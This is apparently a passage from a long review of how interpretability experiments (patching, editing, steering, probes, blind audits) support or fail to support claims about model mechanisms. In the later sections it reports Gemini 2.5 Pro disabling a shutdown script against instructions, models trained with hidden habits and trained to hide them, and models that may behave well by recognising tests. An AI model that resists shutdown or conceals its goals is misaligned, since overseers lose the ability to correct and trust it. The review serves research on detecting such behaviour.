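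Some of these states are harmless. Suppose two numbers always rise and fall together, and later layers use the exact value of the first but only the sign of the second. Ordinary activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5). Patching the second number from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which never occurs normally, but the model behaves exactly as it does with (5, 5). This state doesn't undermine a claim about what controls the model's behaviour, but it could mislead someone studying the intermediate steps, so whether a state is harmless depends on the claim.

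Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case, in which a small network assigns inputs to class A if any of three units is active. The researchers steer each class B input with the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
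| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention turns both B inputs into A, as the researcher hoped. But in the first case it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. The researcher couldn't tell this from the outputs alone. A state like this may also seem harmless in the contexts tested but produce a completely different answer in another.

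They propose training the direction differently. For each patch, they average ordinary activations from inputs that already have the combination of properties the patch is meant to create. The training then penalises patched activations for being far from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to ordinary ones without making the patches less successful. In an artificial task, a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes left out of training.

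Keeping patched states close to ordinary ones makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The method also needs real examples of every combination, and the researcher's own hypothesis determines which examples count. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful states from harmless ones, so they recommend reporting how much patched states differ from ordinary ones and testing each intervention in many contexts.

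## Whether editing a behaviour shows where it is located

Researchers often use a successful edit as evidence of where in a model a behaviour is located. For example, they might propose that truthfulness is located in a particular group of attention heads, edit those heads, and conclude that they were right if the model then gives true answers more often. Broca made the same kind of claim about speech, but his evidence was the loss of a behaviour rather than a change in one.

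### Causal tracing and fact editing

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method meant to find where a model stores a fact, and ROME, which rewrites the fact by changing the model's connection strengths. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. In one example, a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the Space Needle lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, restores the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers, and calculates how much of the lost probability, p, comes back:

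tracing effect = (p after restoring − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001)

If p rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a lookup table and changes it to W + uwᵀ. For an input vector x, this adds (w·x)u to the output. ROME chooses w so that w·x is large for the Space Needle and small for most other subjects, and u so that the model gives the new answer. It normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers because tracing effects were largest in the early layers on average.

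If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each at nine different layers. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the two were hardly related. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success. Including the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

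The last two figures are less striking than they look because edits achieved over 96 percent of the possible change at every layer except the last. Nearly all the difference between layers therefore comes from the last one, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then accounted for only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer to the noisy prompt that tracing uses.

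Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute without removing it. For example, *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) used ROME to change a Llama 3 model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model named Trump when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was the president. Some attention heads in later layers still held the old answer. An edit might also work through a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found with patching.

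Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers in recalling facts, specifically at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same location in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. So tracing may show where models usually recall facts without showing where to edit a particular one.

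### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

ROME edits every layer in the same way, but a different edit might work better in some places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to find the best possible edit for each place. They started from inference-time intervention, an earlier method that steers a model towards true answers as it generates text.

They used Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The simple version of the edit works like this:

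1. Run the model on questions paired with true answers and with false ones, and save each head's activation at the last token.
2. Train a probe on each head to tell the two apart, and select the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. Steer each selected head with the difference between its average activations for true and false answers.

Wang and Veitch then applied the simple edit to 16 heads chosen at random, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. Other language models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score multiplied the two ratings, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

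Wang and Veitch point out that the choice of heads and the edit both come from the same activations, which may weaken this evidence even though the experiment includes the random control that many steering experiments lack. If a probe can barely separate true answers from false ones in some head, the average difference between their activations in that head may be mostly noise. Adding that difference will then do little, even if a better vector in the same head would do a lot. The test may therefore have compared good edits in some heads with bad edits in others.

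### Training the best edit for each place

To give every place a fair chance, Wang and Veitch trained the edits on 6,560 pairs of answers, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. If p₀ is a probability before the edit and p the probability after it, training tries to bring

log[p(true) / p₀(true)] − log[p(false) / p₀(false)]

to a fixed target, 1/(2τ). They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. When τ is 0.5 the target is 1, which means that the edit should make the odds of the true answer over the false one about 2.7 times as high. Having a target stops training from pushing the model further than necessary, which helps to keep its answers informative.

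The edit has the same form as ROME's. If o is the list of outputs from all the heads in a layer, and W is the table that converts them into what the layer adds to the residual stream, the edit adds

(a·o)Wb,

where a and b are trained lists of numbers. The list b determines what the edit adds, and a·o determines how strongly. To confine the edit to chosen heads, Wang and Veitch kept b at zero for all the others.

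When the researchers let the trained edit use every head, the model's answers were almost always both truthful and informative, far better than with the simple edit. They treated this as the result of tuning the whole model, though the edit changed only the attention layers. The trained edit did about as well when confined to the 16 selected heads. On the usual argument, this would be excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there. But the trained edit often did just as well in the random sets of heads where the simple edit had failed.

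Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits worked as well as editing every head, though none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads were typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work as well, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate. The other 19 edits did worse, so location makes some difference, but a head evidently doesn't need an accurate probe to work well.

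The trained edits change the conclusion because the random heads had seemed unable to control truthfulness only when they were poorly edited. If many unrelated places can control truthfulness equally well, success at one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

### Found there or written in

One objection is that training may have added the behaviour to the random heads. The simple edit adds a difference already present between the model's activations, while the trained edit learns from thousands of examples what the answers should be. If so, the simple edit's advantage in the selected heads could still be evidence about where the model represents truth.

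A small example shows that this is possible. Suppose a model answers truthfully if x + y + z is positive. Normally x is 1 before a true answer and −1 before a false one, while y and z are always 0, so truthfulness is located in x. The simple edit adds the average difference between true and false answers, which is 2 for x and 0 for the others. Starting from a false answer, the totals after each edit are:

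| Place edited | Total after the simple edit | Total after a trained edit that adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | −1 | 1 |
| z | −1 | 1 |

This system shows the same pattern Wang and Veitch found in Alpaca-7B, even though its behaviour has one location. Their trained edits therefore show only that a successful edit cannot establish whether a behaviour has one location, not that truthfulness is spread throughout Alpaca-7B.

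They reply to the objection that the simple edit's advantage could come from using the same statistics as the selection. In the example, the simple edit fails at y because y is the same for true and false answers. A probe would already have shown this, so the failure is not independent evidence. The success at x does add evidence, since a probe alone cannot show that the rest of the model responds to x. The simple edit is therefore some evidence that the selected heads carry a signal that affects truthfulness, but little evidence about whether other heads matter.

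Wang and Veitch also say they see no useful sense of localisation in which the right place is only as good as a random one. This goes too far if "good" means good for a trained edit, because x would fail that test too. But they are right about monitoring, because someone who checked a model's truthfulness by watching only the selected heads could miss a change made elsewhere.

The trained edits are also less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch confined b to the chosen heads, but by their description a can use the output of every head in the layer. An edit that writes through one random head may therefore use information about truth from other heads. Hsu and colleagues' steering experiments raised the same problem, because random directions worked surprisingly well once their strength could depend on the activation.

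Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, avoided this by training a fixed list of numbers to add to about 3 percent of a model's heads. These are the percentages of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions that the models got right:

| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads with the best probes | Heads chosen by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
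| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

The heads in the last column were chosen by training a scaling factor for every head and keeping those that training rescaled most. Both these heads and the heads with the best probes beat random ones in all three models. Yet random heads gave between 63 and 94 percent of the improvement from the heads with the best probes. On questions about family relationships, random heads did better than the heads with the best probes in every model.

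Yin and colleagues also found that using heads selected for another task could lower TruthfulQA accuracy by up to 10 points, sometimes to below the level of random heads. This suggests that some heads are particularly connected to the task. It need not conflict with the results of Wang and Veitch, whose selected heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions even with trained edits. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider their results rigorous evidence of this. Yin and colleagues did not compare random heads on written answers, so their experiments don't settle whether the suggestion is right.

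### What would show a location

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what "located" means. If it means only that an edit in that place can change the behaviour, a successful edit is enough, but that is a weak claim. Wang and Veitch's strongest standard is that the place is unique, or at least necessary. To meet it, researchers have to remove things as well as add them. In the example above, setting x to 0 removes the difference between true and false answers, while setting y or z to 0 changes nothing. In a real model, other parts can compensate when an important part is removed, so researchers may have to remove several parts together.

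Hase and colleagues add that an edit alone does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, or whether editing another place would have worked better. To test this, researchers need to make the best edit they can find in each of many places, including random ones. A claim that a particular fact is in a particular layer also needs results for individual facts, because an average over hundreds of facts may show only that the layer is easy to edit.

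In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts through known sets of weights (its connection strengths), then tried to remove the facts. Their method located the facts very accurately, scoring 0.981 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the location where a fact was stored was the better place to remove it for only 17 of 36 facts.

A small set of added weights was the better place to edit for 35 of the 36 facts. This offers a simpler explanation of the result than storage having nothing to do with removal. If about half the facts were stored in those weights, the two answers could agree only about half the time, however good the method was. ROME similarly worked well in most layers, wherever tracing placed the fact.

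In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) placed personal details of invented people in randomly chosen weights, then tried several methods of making the model forget them. They scored how well each method's changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, the existing method that suppressed email addresses best, scored 0.515. A method that was given the locations of the details scored 0.915, but suppressed the addresses only slightly better. It would have been hard to tell from the models' ordinary answers which method had edited the right weights.

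The difference was clearer when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses. They trained the edited models a little further on other people's details, then questioned them up to 200 times about each person. The model edited in the right place leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO did equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods also used different training objectives, so location may not fully explain the difference. Running the same objective on an equally large random set of weights would be a better test.

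The location of a behaviour can also change while researchers are editing the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while training two models further. The circuits moved to different parts of the model, even for a task that a model already did with over 85 percent accuracy, and their attention components moved much more than their MLP components. Even a correct map of a circuit may therefore be wrong after further training.

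Most research on editing concerns facts, because they are easy to define and check. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that patterns found with facts may not hold for other kinds of learning. It is also hard to predict when confining an edit to a chosen place will help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localised editing with ordinary training on examples in five families of models, with predictions written down beforehand. No quick measurement showed which would work better, and in one model the better method depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

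## Evidence that would separate control from understanding

An edit that makes a model more truthful shows what the edit does. Researchers usually also want to draw conclusions about what the model was doing before the edit. Joshi and colleagues propose matching each such claim to its evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions.

### Pearl's three levels

For a model that sometimes refuses requests, with h standing for its activations at some layer, the levels are:

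1. Association: do certain activations go along with refusal? They do if P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal).
2. Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? This concerns P(refusal | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that someone sets h to h′ instead of waiting for it to occur.
3. Counterfactual: the model complied with one particular harmful prompt. Would it have refused that prompt if h had been h′?

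Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher one. Woodward's barometer shows this for the first and second levels, since its needle predicts storms but does not cause them. The two imaginary groups of lithium patients show it for the second and third, since their trial results were identical even though the effects on individual patients differed between the groups.

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. The description is fairer for claims about concepts. What the model would have written "if it had been more honest" depends on which change to its activations counts as more honest, and rerunning the prompt can't show which change that is.

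Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in steering. Suppose adding αv to a model's activations h makes its replies more polite as α grows. The experiment shows that P(polite reply | do(h → h + αv)) changes with α, which is a second-level result. Researchers then often say that the model has a politeness variable and that v is that variable. But v may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and adding v may work through a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily use. To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues would want v to work on new kinds of text, affect little besides politeness, and combine properly with other interventions. For example, if one vector is politeness and another is French, adding both should produce polite French.

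### How often papers claim too much

Joshi and colleagues used the levels to count overstated claims, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. One of the 186 claims had no empirical method to compare. Of the other 185, 86 matched their evidence, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong, so 53.5 percent were overstated. Papers about circuits overstated more of their claims than applied papers did (64 percent on average, against 35 percent). The rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the overstatement.

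The language model Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the claims, and people checked 43 of them against the original papers. When seven models later classified all the claims from fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent, and Opus found a gap in only 42 percent. The models' agreement about the strength of the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

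The coding rules are a bigger problem than the annotators. The rules put "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" at the third level, counterfactual claims, even if the paper hedged. Yet the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, the lowest level. "The circuit" implies that only one circuit exists, which is a claim about identifiability, not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Inflated wording also does not necessarily mean that a result is wrong, and Joshi and colleagues mention one such paper whose findings several groups had replicated.

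Whether a particular claim is true depends on which rival explanations its author has eliminated, and different tests eliminate different rivals.

### Random controls and a dead salmon

The simplest rival explanation for a successful intervention is that almost any intervention would have produced the same result. Researchers can test for this by steering with random directions, editing random attention heads, or moving brain lesions to random locations. Repeating the experiment on an untrained network is a broader test, because it can expose a fault in the whole method.

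In 2009 neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found places that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of points, and testing 10,000 of them with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each will produce about 500 false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing.

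One of its experiments used BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers trained probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random connection strengths. Probes on every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did reliably better than probes on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers reliably beat the random copies. In a small Pythia model, a probe could predict a good deal about where places are (R² about 0.45) from the numbers the model assigns to their names, before any layer had processed them. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, and trained layers did somewhat better than that.

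BERT may still have learned something about film reviews despite these results. The words themselves carry much of the information, and it remains after they pass through random layers. Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained copy, rather than with guessing, separates what the model learned from what was already in the input.

Probes only observe, but the control works for interventions too. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps "found" algorithms in untrained models, and Makelov and colleagues found an effective patching direction in an MLP with random connections. The arithmetic is easy. If a researcher runs the method on B untrained networks and k of them score at least as well as the real one, then

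p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists versions that need less compute, such as randomising one block or shuffling the labels. Some of these take only one run of the model, so there is little excuse for leaving the test out. But it is easy to pass without understanding anything, since a vector that beats a hundred random ones may still have the wrong label.

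### Specificity and ordinary use

An intervention can beat every random control and still work by disturbing something that many behaviours depend on. To test whether it is specific, researchers can check its effect on behaviours it should leave unchanged. Li and Subramani's circuits did badly on this test, because removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did.

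Steering one concept can change another partly because their directions overlap. If a model reads another concept along a direction w, steering with αv changes that reading by α(w·v), which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues (2026), who added a training penalty that pushed features towards right angles. Intervening on one feature then interfered less with the others. Later layers can still mix directions that start out separate, so researchers have to check the model's behaviour as well as the angles.

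Running the same edit on more tasks takes little effort, although nobody can try every task. A specific effect is useful, but producing one doesn't require understanding. A light switch controls one lamp and nothing else in the house, and people who know nothing about wiring can use it.

Another possible explanation is that the part does nothing in ordinary use and affects the behaviour only when a researcher intervenes on it, like the emergency override in the two-number example. Ruling this out requires showing that the part varies with the behaviour on ordinary inputs, and that the behaviour changes accordingly when this variation is removed or swapped within its normal range. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration met only the first condition.

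Some recent models do part of their reasoning in activations instead of written words, and researchers had used patterns in these hidden steps to explain the models' answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Aswal and colleagues (2026), among others, which found that the patterns appear on ordinary inputs but the hidden steps often do not cause the answers.

This test takes more work than a random control, and a working part can fail it if other parts do the same job. A part that passes belongs to the ordinary process, but we may still not know what it computes. Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace" neuron would pass easily, even though it only relays an answer that earlier parts computed.

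### Predicting the next experiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of why new interventions are so valuable. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Three circuits might explain it:

| Experiment | Real output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
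| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three candidates fit the network's ordinary behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. The last two experiments eliminate every candidate except "both". In a larger network, further experiments may eliminate more candidates, but they can never restore an eliminated one.

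An explanation is more credible if it predicts a result beforehand, because people can usually fit an explanation to a result they have already seen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three popular tools help anyone make such predictions. They started from odd behaviours they had found in ordinary conversations with models. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

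The forecaster was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In the true cases the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false ones by at most 15. Sometimes the forecaster could also consult a tool that reads activations:

- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features
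- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations

None of the tools improved the forecasts. This held for two target models and for forecasters from three companies, even after the researchers had another model tune the instructions for each tool overnight. The tools' output often mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where this was true.

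The result is sobering, but it provides little evidence about steering and patching. Karvonen and colleagues left those methods out because a forecaster who can intervene is close to running the experiment. They also don't know how accurate the best possible forecast would be, since some edits may have effects that nobody could foresee.

A forecaster can also predict well without understanding. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the results of such experiments, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. Experience of similar cases was apparently enough, and neither model needed special access to the target's internals. An experienced nurse may foresee how a patient will react to a drug without knowing what it does in the body. Predictions are better evidence about a mechanism when the experiment is unlike earlier ones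 and the rival explanations predict different outcomes.

Failed predictions are also informative if people report them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they expected a classifier built from a sparse autoencoder's readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data. It mostly did not, which was one reason they cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. Writing down a prediction before an experiment takes little effort, but interpretability researchers seldom do it.

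### Writing out a substitute

A more demanding test is to replace part of the model with the explanation itself. Suppose a researcher thinks a feature detects French. They write a rule that gives the feature a value of 5 on French text and 0 otherwise, put these values into the model in place of the real ones, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting text. One way to score the rule is

share explained = (error with the average − error with the rule) / (error with the average − normal error).

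If the error is normally 3.0, rises to 3.4 when the feature is held at its average, and is 3.1 with the rule, the share is (3.4 − 3.1)/(3.4 − 3.0) = 0.75. The remaining quarter comes from something the label "French" leaves out. This test rules out the possibility, which most other tests miss, that the explanation is roughly right but omits much of what the part does.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) proposes this as a way to measure progress. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones. Small transformers are easier to work with, and Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote some of them completely as programs.

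Gao's team instead trains new models to have simple circuits. A well-known 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. The new models handle tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. The team checks these circuits by replacing everything outside them with its average over all kinds of text, not just over examples of the task, which is a harder test. The results show that a network can work in a way people can follow, but not that ordinary language models do.

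Writing a substitute takes a lot of work, and Gao points out that researchers have little incentive to do it, because a paper with a stricter test and a lower score looks less impressive. The substitute must be something a person can read and work through, because a second neural network trained to imitate the part would pass without explaining anything. With that condition, this is probably the hardest of the tests to pass without understanding.

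### Agreement between methods

A finding may also be an artifact of the method. Neuroscientists discovered that they had misjudged the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex only when they made the same lesion with a toxin instead of suction.

If two methods each picked 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads at random, they would share 16 × 16 / 1,024 = 0.25 heads on average. An overlap of eight would be striking unless both methods started from the same probes. It is easy to overestimate how independent two sources of evidence are. For example, Joshi and colleagues warn that their seven annotating models learned from many of the same texts, so the models could agree and all be wrong.

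Braun's seven wordings of the training prompts gave seven different steering vectors, so researchers who had tried only one wording might have thought they had found the only direction. Using a second method roughly doubles the work, and even if both methods locate a process in the same place, researchers may still not know how it works. For example, neurologists agreed for decades that the hippocampus matters for memory without knowing how it contributes.

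### Finding a planted flaw

People who know what they are looking for tend to find it, so in a blind audit, one team gives a model a flaw and another team has to find it without being told what it is.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses at its habit. It succeeded if any guess was right.

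| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to generate a wide range of prompts, without using the target model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped with some of the easier models, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but not with the harder ones.

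The result for honesty steering casts some doubt on the vector's label. Sheshadri and colleagues made the vector by contrasting honest replies with dishonest ones, so it should have encouraged confessions. But steering may not have made the models less honest, because the investigator saw the steered reply next to the ordinary one and may have been misled by the steered reply. Investigators also often failed to use good evidence from other tools, so a blind audit tests the investigator as much as the tool.

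Tools that read activations have done better in blind audits than in the forecasting test by Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest that this is because narrow training leaves unusual traces. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, that word may be active as the model begins to reply, even though nobody has mentioned it. An ordinary oddity, such as the misread code, is usually caused by something in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place. Success in finding planted flaws may therefore not carry over to natural ones.

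Planting flaws takes a lot of work, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers can now run the test with much less work. An investigator can pass it by discovering that a model flatters people, which is valuable to know about the model's behaviour but doesn't require understanding the mechanism behind it.

### The pragmatists' case

This testing may seem unnecessary if a method is already useful. Nanda's team used to aim to explain every part of a network. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says the most ambitious version of that aim is "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real goal, try the simplest methods first, and judge them by results. Their main example is Anthropic's use of steering to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The steering was useful even though it relied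 on what they call "highly-incomplete" understanding.

Nanda and colleagues have a good argument from experience. In 2024 their team spent months making sparse autoencoders approximate activations more closely, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned much more from trying to use the autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues also take understanding into account, since they count blind audits and testing a hypothesis's prediction as suitable tasks.

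Another example from Nanda and colleagues shows where usefulness can mislead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that the system would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added a line saying that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they concluded that it had simply been confused.

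That conclusion is partly inferred from the fact that the extra line worked. A model with some tendency to avoid shutdown might also comply when firmly told to allow it. The model's written reasoning is separate evidence of confusion, so the conclusion is plausible, but the extra line's success alone would not have established it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that mechanistic explanation is attainable. An advanced model's connection strengths fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to steer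 models.

They also cite a study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The parts the researchers identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say interpretability has produced roughly no returns. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this with a list of practical gains, including an image classifier that researchers improved in 2013 by examining what it responded to. Those gains are real, but a partly wrong explanation can also lead to a better design, just as mistaken theories have led to useful drugs.

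The point about rare cases is the strongest of these, but it applies to every summary of a model, including test scores and steering vectors. The point about size is weaker, since people can explain the pressure of a gas in a few sentences even though it contains far more molecules than anyone could list. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, because they object to explanations at the wrong level and quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work "at the level of most invariances". Woodward asks much the same of an explanation, and his account doesn't require the parts to be single neurons. At any level, researchers still have to show that a pattern's label describes it correctly.

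Joshi and colleagues make a more general reply to the pragmatists, which is that success on a task is evidence about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task and fail elsewhere. For that, the researcher must have got something right about the mechanism, whether or not they set out to find it. Their example is the classifiers that failed on unfamiliar data. Gao compares repair without understanding to changing a program's settings until it works, which leaves you unable to predict when it will break.

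The history of lithium suggests that this reply is right but easy to overstate. Doctors used lithium safely on new patients for decades without knowing how it treats mania, because new patients' bodies were much like old ones. Their partial knowledge of the mechanism did help with unusual patients. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, for instance, so a doctor can expect trouble in a patient whose kidneys are failing before seeing it happen. Language models are less stable than human bodies. Companies replace them every few months, and a vector or a list of heads from one model does not fit the next. A pragmatist can test everything again each time, which is reasonable as long as failures show up in the tests, but much less reassuring if the worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises the tests.

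### The tests applied to two cases

The case for low serotonin as a cause of depression and the case for truthfulness being located in 16 attention heads both began with a successful intervention. This is how they fare:

| Test | Serotonin drugs and depression | Truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | The drugs beat placebo, but so does bupropion, which hardly affects serotonin | The chosen heads beat random heads with a simple edit, but often not with a trained one |
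| Specificity | SSRIs act mainly on the serotonin pump, though relief could come from a general dulling of emotion | Answers stayed informative, but the main score covered little else |
| Ordinary use | Most measurements show no shortage in untreated patients, though one small scan study found less serotonin release | The chosen heads differ between true and false answers, but nobody has shown that the model's own answers depend on this |
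| Predicting new interventions | Lowering serotonin hardly affects most healthy people, but often brings depression back in patients who recovered on SSRIs | Random heads should have worked poorly, but some worked as well as editing every head |
| Written substitute | Not possible at present | Not tried in these experiments |
| Independent methods | Genetic and spinal fluid studies find no difference, while some scans do | Two ways of choosing heads both beat random choice, but random heads gave most of the benefit in two of three models |
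| Blind audit | No serotonin measurement can pick out people with depression | A different honesty vector made investigators less successful |

Psychiatrists cannot fill some of the gaps in the middle column without better ways to measure a living brain. The gaps in the right column are easier to fill, because anyone can download the models. For example, Wang and Veitch's strictest standard requires a removal experiment, which needs only questions that a model already answers truthfully and many random sets of 16 heads for comparison.
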